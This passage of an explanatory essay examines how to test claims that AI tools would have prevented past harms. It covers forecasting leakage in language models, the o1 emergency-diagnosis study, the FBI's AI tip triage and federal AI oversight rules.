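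A model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff, so researchers can compare its forecasts of events before and after that date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

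The models scored about 0.11 on the 201 questions whose answers came before every model's cutoff. They scored about 0.26 on the 276 whose answers came after every cutoff, slightly worse than always answering 50%. The gap might exist only because the newer questions were harder.

To check this, Li's team compared two models on the same questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions therefore almost certainly came from text written after the events.

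An advocate might tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li and colleagues tried this, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between old and new questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars so heavily. A famous attack would probably be among the cases where the instruction works worst. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble ignoring an ending they had read.

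Reading the model's explanation does not help much either. Models that write out long chains of reasoning avoided mentioning later events in almost 99% of their explanations, yet they had a larger gap between old and new questions than other models did.

A model's stated cutoff is not completely reliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka's team told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the company's instructions to the model contain no newer facts.

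Leakage is worse for some prediction tasks than for others. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tested whether a model's predictions of credit downgrades, made from companies' earnings calls, were stronger for the years its training covered, and found little sign that they were. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that a model's apparent skill at predicting companies' investment shrank after the model's training cutoff but did not disappear. Few people write about one firm's spending in one quarter, so the training text may contain little information about it.

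### Searching the web as it used to be

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers who test them on past events set the search engine to return only pages from before a chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on Google for 393 Metaculus questions. A third of the 38,879 pages contained information from after the date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong hint about the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. The results on DuckDuckGo were worse.

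One question, with a date limit in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article. The article's text did not reveal the answer, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, Google returned a timeline of the two countries' conflicts up to 2025, which strongly hinted at the answer because it included no war.

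El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions about events after its cutoff, so that any leak had to come from the pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |

The clean pages made no difference, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from leaks. Google had returned a page with the answer for each of the 93 questions, so the effect over all questions would be smaller. But leaks are more common for older events, because website owners have had longer to update their pages. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

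Some information about later events would still leak even if every page were old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and found the city's Institute of Virology prominent in the results. The institute existed then, but few people outside its field had reason to care about it until the Covid-19 pandemic. The search engine ranks old pages using what became important later, much as someone with hindsight would pick out three of the eight reports about Manda Bay.

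Builders of forecasting systems have added more defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters searches by date, uses a second model to discard leaky pages, limits its other tools to the same date and blocks sites that record the answers. These defences should catch most of the obvious leaks. Paleka's team points out that filtering may also remove an article that originally pointed to the wrong answer, because its owner later added the right one. The model then gets an easier set of pages than a forecaster at the time would have had. A stored copy of the web from the right date avoids this problem, if one exists.

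### Questions that only hindsight would ask

Some questions about past events give away their answers because only one answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. For example, a researcher in 2025 could have asked a model to predict, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, but a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model given the test date could therefore answer "no" correctly without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way.

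Questions that researchers write from old news reports are worse. One test set includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand. Paleka's team estimated that more than 90% of the questions in that set were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though it admitted that this judgment was subjective.

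Claims that an AI tool would have prevented an attack usually depend on a question that already contains part of the answer. Bailey's imagined query about Hamburg and Florida flight schools is one example. Another is asking a model whether three reports suggest a threat to an airfield in Lamu County, which tells the model the place, the target and that somebody is worried.

### Models trained only on old text

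Researchers can avoid leakage from the training text by building a model from scratch on text written before a given year. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models, each trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It tests how well the models predict share returns from headlines, then repeats the test with a version whose training text runs past the headlines' dates. The strength of the prediction rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which suggests that leakage increased it by about a sixth.

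Testing a model trained only on text from before an event can show whether that text contained a usable signal, but not what a leading model would have done with it, because the models trained this way are far smaller and weaker. Training a leading model for each cutoff date would cost far too much, and there may not be enough old text to do it.

### Forecasting what has not happened yet

The best remedy is to test models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, then wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark made up only of such questions. At the time, the best models did worse than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

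AI systems have since caught up with the superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Metaculus, which also uses live questions, has seen the same trend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten Metaculus professional forecasters beat the top ten AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26, no real difference, in the summer of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

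Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024 while working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

A more important objection for claims about prevention is that ForecastBench entrants can see the market price on half of the questions. These questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where the price is in effect a crowd's forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entries, most of them AI systems, did significantly worse than they would have done by copying the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed signs of beating it. The benchmark's own models, which have no access to news,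 scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

A market price exists only for questions people are already betting on, and nobody was running a market on an attack at Manda Bay. In one count, about half of ForecastBench's questions came from a database of armed conflicts, but those questions are about whether the number of events in a region will rise. A model could be excellent at predicting that without being able to name the next target.

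Forecasting rare events well also improves a Brier score only slightly. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gets every rare event exactly right but guesses on the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who has no special skill with rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets a better score of about 0.1. A high place on a forecasting leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast massacres.

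A forecast of harm also doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that models tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions that ask "if this happens, how likely is that?" Questions about causes are even harder to score, because researchers can't observe what happens both with and without a given change. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

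### Seventy-nine emergency patients in Boston

Unpublished cases are easier to find in medicine. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, with doctors on real records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. At each stage of a patient's care, the model had only the information then in the record.

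The researchers randomly chose 80 patients who had been admitted from the emergency room to a ward or intensive care during a two-week period, and could retrieve records for 79. They took the text available in each record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission. From the same text, o1 and two experienced doctors of internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the full record, scored the lists without being told who had written them. When they tried to guess who had written a list, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

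| Lists with the right diagnosis or one very close to it | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At the first assessment, o1 was right for 52 of the 79 patients, compared with 43 and 38 for the doctors. On its own, a lead of nine patients could be due to chance, but o1 was ahead at every stage. The final version appeared in *Science* in April 2026 with 76 patients, according to Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the result as 67% against 55%. o1 dates from 2024, and today's models would probably do better.

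Hospital records are not on the web, so o1's training text is very unlikely to have included these patients. The same study used 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which o1 could have seen in training. The model's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest leak.

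Some of the model's information came from people who had already thought about the diagnosis. The nurse's record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included the treating doctors' reasoning, much as the sepsis alerts drew on doctors' orders. The comparison with the two doctors is still fair because they read the same text. But the study did not score the treating doctors, whom an AI would have to improve on.

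The first doctor correctly diagnosed nine fewer patients than o1 at the nurse's assessment and three fewer at admission, so much of the model's advantage was in reaching the diagnosis earlier. Whether a few hours matter depends on the disease. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often more about how urgently to see someone, where to send them and what to do immediately than about the exact diagnosis. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur adds that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. A list of five possible diseases usually includes about four that the patient does not have.

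The *Science* paper calls for prospective trials, which follow patients from the day the tool is switched on. A hospital could randomly choose which shifts use the tool, as the Thai hospital did with its sepsis alert, and count deaths and serious complications among everyone who came in. If, hypothetically, the model reduced the share of patients suffering serious harm from 5% to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group. A busy emergency department sees that many within months, so such a trial is practical.

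### The files in which nothing happened

All 79 patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the study could not show how often o1 would list a blood clot in the lung for someone with a pulled muscle. Claims that a model would have foreseen an attack usually have the same gap, since the advocate shows the model only the file of the person who went on to kill.

Anyone can test a claim that a language model would have flagged a past harm by also giving the model similar files on cases where no harm followed. In a hypothetical example, the police have a file on a man who later attacked a crowd. They add 200 files on people who were reported by the public for similar reasons in the same months but did no harm. They put the 201 files in random order and ask the model the same question about each, without hinting at an attack.

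If the model flags the attacker and about 60 of the other people in the 200 files, and one reported person in 10,000 goes on to attack somebody, then only about one in 3,000 of those it flags would do so, even if it never missed an attacker. If it flags the attacker and only one other person, about one in 50 of those flagged would be an attacker, which would be well worth an investigator's time. An estimate from 200 files is rough, but it is enough to tell a useless alarm from a promising one.

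Leakage can spoil this test too, because a model whose training text covers the attack may pick out the attacker by name. The police should therefore also ask about him without the file, giving only his name, the town and the date. If the model still raises the alarm, the file did not cause it. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, recommend a similar test for other prediction programs, comparing them with a forecast made from background facts alone. Another option is to remove the names from the file, but this can also remove real evidence, as *Anonymization and Information Loss* found with companies. The safest test uses only unpublished files on events that happened after the model's release.

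## How to check a claim that a tool would have prevented harm

A police force that tested a language model on 201 old files would learn how often the model flags harmless people, but not whether a flag would have saved anyone. Checking the whole claim takes seven steps, most of which need only public documents and some arithmetic.

### Seven steps

1. Rewrite the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. It should name the harm, the version of the tool, the data available and their date, the alarm threshold, and the action that would have followed. "Facial recognition would have caught the Boston bombers" might become "NeoFace, as sold in April 2013, would have ranked Dzhokhar Tsarnaev among the first 50 faces in the photographs that officials held on 17 April, and detectives would have found him by 10 p.m. the next day". The longer version immediately rules out the Facebook photograph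 that produced the famous match.

2. Run the tool on every comparable case, including those where nothing happened. Primer's three reports about Manda Bay mean little without a count of the warnings that its software would have raised from all the other reports of 2019. The testers should fix the settings before they see any results, load the records in the order they arrived, and check for leakage. If nobody will run such a test, it is still worth asking how many cases the advocate looked at before choosing this one.

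3. Compare the tool with a simple baseline and with what people already knew. In Chicago, a prior arrest picked out about as large a share of murder victims as a place on the police list did. In the 9/11 case, the CIA already knew who Khalid al-Mihdhar was. The baseline should be the best cheap alternative, not whoever failed on the day. For the Chandler crashes, that means an alert driver.

4. Count the alarms and the cost of acting on them. If b is the base rate, then

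   false alarms per correct flag = (1 − b) ÷ b × false-alarm rate ÷ capture rate

In people with new diabetes, at a base rate of 1%, REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer program, would raise about 26 false alarms for each cancer it detects (99 × 0.189 ÷ 0.73). The burden depends on what staff do about each alarm.

5. Put a range on each link of the prevention chain. The two inquiries into Manda Bay could not agree on whether better defences would have stopped the attack, so a single number for "the action works" would be false precision. If each of the five links lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 1% and 8%. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, since five links seldom all sit at the same end of their ranges. The link with the widest range, relative to its size, is the one to investigate first.

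6. Look for trials and field records. Waymo's replay of the Chandler crashes mattered much less once its cars had driven 271 million miles on real roads. A randomised trial that counts harms is the best evidence. A before-and-after comparison is much weaker, and anyone who offers one should repeat it with false start dates, the test that exposed Chicago's apparent saving of 47 lives a year.

7. Note who made the claim and whether other people can check the data. NEC sells NeoFace, and its account of the Boston test let readers assume that a police booking photograph had matched. But an interested party can be right. Waymo's own figures held up when an insurers' institute made a separate count.

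The table gives the link that most weakens each of the main claims.

| Claim | Weakest link | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition would have named the Boston bombers | The right photograph in the gallery | Re-run against a million mugshots | Unlikely for one brother, possible for the other |
| A phone-records database would have exposed a 9/11 hijacker | Nobody already knew | Review of secret files | Not supported |
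| Software would have warned of the Manda Bay attack | A warning that stands out from the others | Two Pentagon inquiries | Open, but testable |
| Chicago's list held the people who would be shot | Someone acts in time | Matched comparison of 426 people | Some predictive power, no sign of fewer shootings |
| Crime forecasts cut crime by 7.4% | Nobody already knew | Randomised trial in Los Angeles | Better forecasts, effect on crime unproven |
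| Sepsis alerts save lives | Nobody already knew | Randomised trial on 45 wards | Supported for a simple alert, unproven for machine learning |
| AI would have caught breast cancers sooner | The action works | Randomised trial of 105,934 women | More cancers found, later benefit uncertain |
| AI finds pancreatic cancer up to three years early | The action works | Old scans of 63 patients | Detection supported, no evidence on deaths |
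| A driverless car would have avoided fatal crashes | A driverless car on the spot | 271.3 million miles on the road | Strongly supported for serious injuries |
| A language model would have foreseen the harm | A flag without leakage | Forecasts of future events | Good forecasts, prevention untested |

### Two school shootings and the FBI's AI

In May 2026 FBI director Kash Patel said on Sean Hannity's podcast that AI had helped the bureau stop school shootings in two states. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that agents in North Carolina had a tip and were "able to triage it with artificial intelligence", meaning that software sorted it by urgency. In New York, he said, the tip came from "our private-sector partners who are building out AI infrastructure". The newspaper's summary adds that AI systems also analysed the New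 York tip, but in the remarks it quotes about that case, Patel credits only a tip from companies that build AI.

Patel named neither case, so even the first step is difficult. The best match in North Carolina is Zachary Newell of Newport. According to the federal prosecutors' announcement, *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of North Carolina, 2025), he posted threats on YouTube on 26 and 27 August 2025, including one to attack a preschool. On 31 August Google reported them to the FBI's National Threat Operations Center, which receives tips. Fox 4's *Man who allegedly vowed to 'shoot up' preschoolers caught by FBI* adds that Google had already linked the account to an email address registered to Newell, with phone numbers and a street address. Sheriff's deputies confronted him at home the same day. He pleaded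 guilty to making online threats, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

The best match in New York is the case of a 16-year-old at Benjamin Cardozo High School in Queens, who posted on Instagram at 10:17 a.m. on 18 September 2025 that he was about to shoot up the school. According to the police commissioner's timeline in Fox 5 NY's *Teen arrested at Benjamin Cardozo High School after posting threat on Instagram*, the FBI became aware of the threat at about 11:33, police responded at 11:45, and officers found a loaded pistol with 13 rounds in the boy's backpack.

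Even here, accounts of the tip's source conflict. Queens District Attorney's *Cardozo High School Student Charged with Gun Possession and Making Terroristic Threat* names Meta, Instagram's owner, while AP (2025) reports that the commissioner said a person who saw the post alerted the FBI. Patel may also have meant another case, such as the alleged plot by three upstate students that *Girl obsessed with Sandy Hook, Columbine allegedly plotted school massacre* (Rumpf-Whitten, 2026) described three weeks before the podcast.

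Landes, in *FBI Director Kash Patel Claims AI Stopped School Shootings*, objects that nobody has independently confirmed either prevention. If these are the right cases, that is too sweeping, because prosecutors and police have documented both arrests, and in Queens they found a loaded gun inside the school. But the prosecutors' announcements do not mention AI. *FBI stops armed 16-year-old NYC student who vowed to shoot up school*, by Hoffman, reports that on the day of the Queens arrest Patel himself credited quick action by police and FBI personnel.

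### What the software could have added

FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* describes the most likely tool. The software estimates the probability that a tip is worth pursuing and puts the highest-scoring tips first in the queue for human review. FedScoop obtained a September 2019 FBI email that describes the algorithms as "up and running", although Patel said the bureau had never used AI before his team arrived. So the bureau's past practice, the natural baseline, already included a tip-scoring program.

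Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) describes an article in which Patel lists tools that transcribe calls, summarise them and compare them with other complaints. He linked these tools to the North Carolina case, but transcription would have added little there if the tip was Google's report, which was presumably in writing.

FedScoop quotes an FBI official telling an audience that a person still assesses every tip. If so, the score affects only how soon someone reads a tip, and Patel's claim depends on the time saved. Newell's threats had been online for four days before Google reported them, and deputies reached him on the day of the report. Faster sorting could have prevented a shooting only if he would otherwise have attacked within hours of the report.

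Minutes could have mattered much more in Queens, where a boy with a loaded gun was sitting in class. The FBI knew of the post 76 minutes after it appeared, and police responded 12 minutes later. Nobody has published when the tip arrived or how long it waited. At a rate of one tip a minute, the software would have saved 40 minutes if 40 other tips were ahead of it, which would be a real benefit, but only three minutes if three were ahead.

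A simple keyword filter might have done as well. Both threats contained the words "shoot" and "school", so a filter that moved reports with those words to the top of the queue would have caught them. Cardozo also did not screen students for weapons. A metal detector would have been cheaper and would not have depended on a tip, and it could have found the gun at the door before the boy posted anything. QNS reports that students walked through newly installed detectors the next morning.

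To roughly estimate the software's contribution in Queens, suppose there was a 10% to 70% chance that the boy would have opened fire if the police had come too late, and a 1% to 20% chance that they would have come too late without the score. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% to 14% chance that the software prevented a shooting. Both input ranges are guesses. The FBI's queue logs could narrow the second a great deal, but no record can do much to narrow the first.

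In Newport the estimate would be lower. The U.S. attorney said after the sentencing that the FBI's quick response had prevented a shooting, but WITN's *Deputies charge Newport man with making threat against preschool after FBI tip* (2025) reports that the threat was against an unnamed preschool, and neither of the prosecutors' announcements mentions a weapon. The arrest was not necessarily a mistake, since police cannot wait to find out which threats are serious, but officials who count every such arrest as a prevented massacre will overstate how many were prevented.

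Patel spoke of thousands of tips a week, but the FBI also has not said how many get high scores or how many dangerous ones get low scores. The 2019 email gives reason to worry about missed dangerous tips. In it, an FBI computer specialist wrote that the new procedure would have closed two specific tips, and that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this" after the launch. A tool that speeds up one urgent tip and delays or closes another could do more harm than good, and a list of successes would not show this.

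A week after the podcast, Patel asked a Senate subcommittee for $12.53 billion for the bureau's next budget. His written testimony, *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026), does not mention either case or the use of AI to sort tips. The omission is only weak evidence against the claim because the statement is short, but a budget hearing would have been an obvious place to make the claim.

AI may have played a bigger part at the companies than at the FBI. If Meta's software found the Instagram post, Meta's AI, not the FBI's, started the chain of events that put police in the school. Detection by a company helps only if the company tells the police, which OpenAI did not do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

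### Records that would settle it

The FBI could support or refute Patel's claim without revealing which words raise a tip's score. For each of the two cases it would need to release:

- the times at which the tip arrived, a person first opened it, and the bureau contacted local police;
- the tip's place in the queue, and the place it would have had in order of arrival;
- the version of the software, and whether the person who opened the tip had seen its score.

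It would also need to report how many tips came in during the same month, how many scored as high as these two, how many of those led police to a weapon or a credible plan, and how many serious tips scored low. Releasing these totals matters more than releasing the two case files, because two good outcomes cannot show how often the software is wrong.

If the FBI considers even the times too sensitive to release, someone with clearance could check them and publish a conclusion. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for the NSA's 12 phone-record cases. The Justice Department's inspector general could also do it, having already audited the FBI's compliance with AI requirements (DOJ Office of the Inspector General).

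According to the public evidence, people quickly passed on two threats and police acted on both. In one case, they acted against a boy who had a loaded gun at school. The evidence does not show that the outcome would have been different without the FBI's AI.

### Errors that make a useful tool look useless

An auditor who follows the seven steps can still reject a good tool, partly because failures are easier to notice than successes. In Lehner and Yeo's example, the clinician finds 25 extra cancers because of the AI and misses 10 because of it. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, but a correct diagnosis rarely does. Lehner and Yeo assume an 80% chance that a miss caused by the AI is discovered and a 1% chance that a success is. The hospital would then learn of about eight of the 10 misses and probably none of the 25 successes.

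They also assign values to the outcomes on an invented scale. The AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40, but the value to the hospital falls to 0.15 once they include the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a visible AI error. The hospital would therefore be better off without a tool that helps its patients. Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because doctors reviewing an AI's mistake may wrongly believe that they would not have made it.

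Tests can also make a tool look worse than it is if they are as small as Shreveport's or if staff ignore the tool, as Chicago's commanders mostly did. Old results may also still be cited after the product has changed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model as having missed 67% of sepsis cases and incorrectly alerted on 18% of patients. Both figures are for the first version, not the much better one that followed in 2022, and the 18% includes correct alerts.

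Two checks guard against these errors. The first is to compare the largest benefit the test could have missed with the smallest benefit that would justify the price. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of crime forecasts. If a burglary costs its victims and the town $5,000 (an invented figure), the software would have paid for itself by preventing five burglaries a year, or about 3.5% of the roughly 143 a year that Plainfield recorded at its 2018 rate. In the Los Angeles trial, crime was 1% lower with the forecasts than with an analyst's map, with a margin of error of six points either way. The trial therefore could not rule out a 7% reduction in crime, twice what Plainfield needed, or a 5% increase. It is accurate to say that such a trial found no significant effect, but that is a poor reason to reject the software.

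This check is also the only way to account for deterrence. Case files don't include burglaries that were never attempted, so the check has to compare total crime with and without the tool, and that comparison is usually imprecise.

The other check is to draw a random sample of all the cases in which the tool was running, including uneventful ones. For each case, the auditor records which version was in use, whether anybody saw the flag and what they did about it. Random sampling makes a success as likely to be picked as a failure, and the records let the auditor tell a tool that does not work from one that nobody used. In Chicago, home visits reached fewer than 5% of the people on the pilot list, and even a small sample would have shown this within months. But a buyer should not assume that an unused tool would have worked. If officers in one city ignored the tool, officers in the next may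 do the same unless the procedure changes.

### Who can demand the evidence

The main rule for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* describes its requirements. Agencies had 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and to document those safeguards. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data must still test the system by other means, such as querying it systematically.

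The FBI listed 50 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, nine of them high-impact. In January 2026, less than three months before the deadline, FedScoop reported that none of the nine had completed the required risk-management steps. By August the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to its chief AI officer (FedScoop, 2026).

The memo could prompt useful testing, but it leaves large gaps for anyone checking a claim of prevented harm. Agencies classify their own systems, and software that ranks tips for a person to read can fall outside the strict "high-impact" category. The Department of Homeland Security uses a language model to summarise and categorise tips to its immigration enforcement agency, and the inventory entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (DHS), labels this "not high-impact". Under expected benefits, the department writes that the tool helps staff identify urgent tips more quickly.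 It gives no measurement there, though it could have started by comparing response times before and after the launch.

Outsiders also get limited information. The Justice Department counted 114 high-impact uses among its 315 AI uses in 2025, but it left every risk-management field blank for a face-matching tool that the U.S. Marshals Service was considering, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The department also withheld some details from its 2024 inventory because they were sensitive for law enforcement, according to its notes in *AI Inventory* (DOJ). Withholding details may be justified for methods, but it is harder to justify for error rates.

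The memo also does not govern public statements, so an official can credit an AI system with saving a school without producing the records, even if the system has passed every required test. Congress is better placed to ask for those records, since the senators who received Patel's budget request could make part of the AI funding conditional on receiving the queue times and monthly totals.

The memo also applies only to federal agencies, but city police forces, school districts and hospitals buy many of the tools that advocates promote after a tragedy. These buyers can write their own rule into the contract, for example by making full payment depend on a silent test on their own data, followed by a launch in randomly chosen wards, districts or schools.
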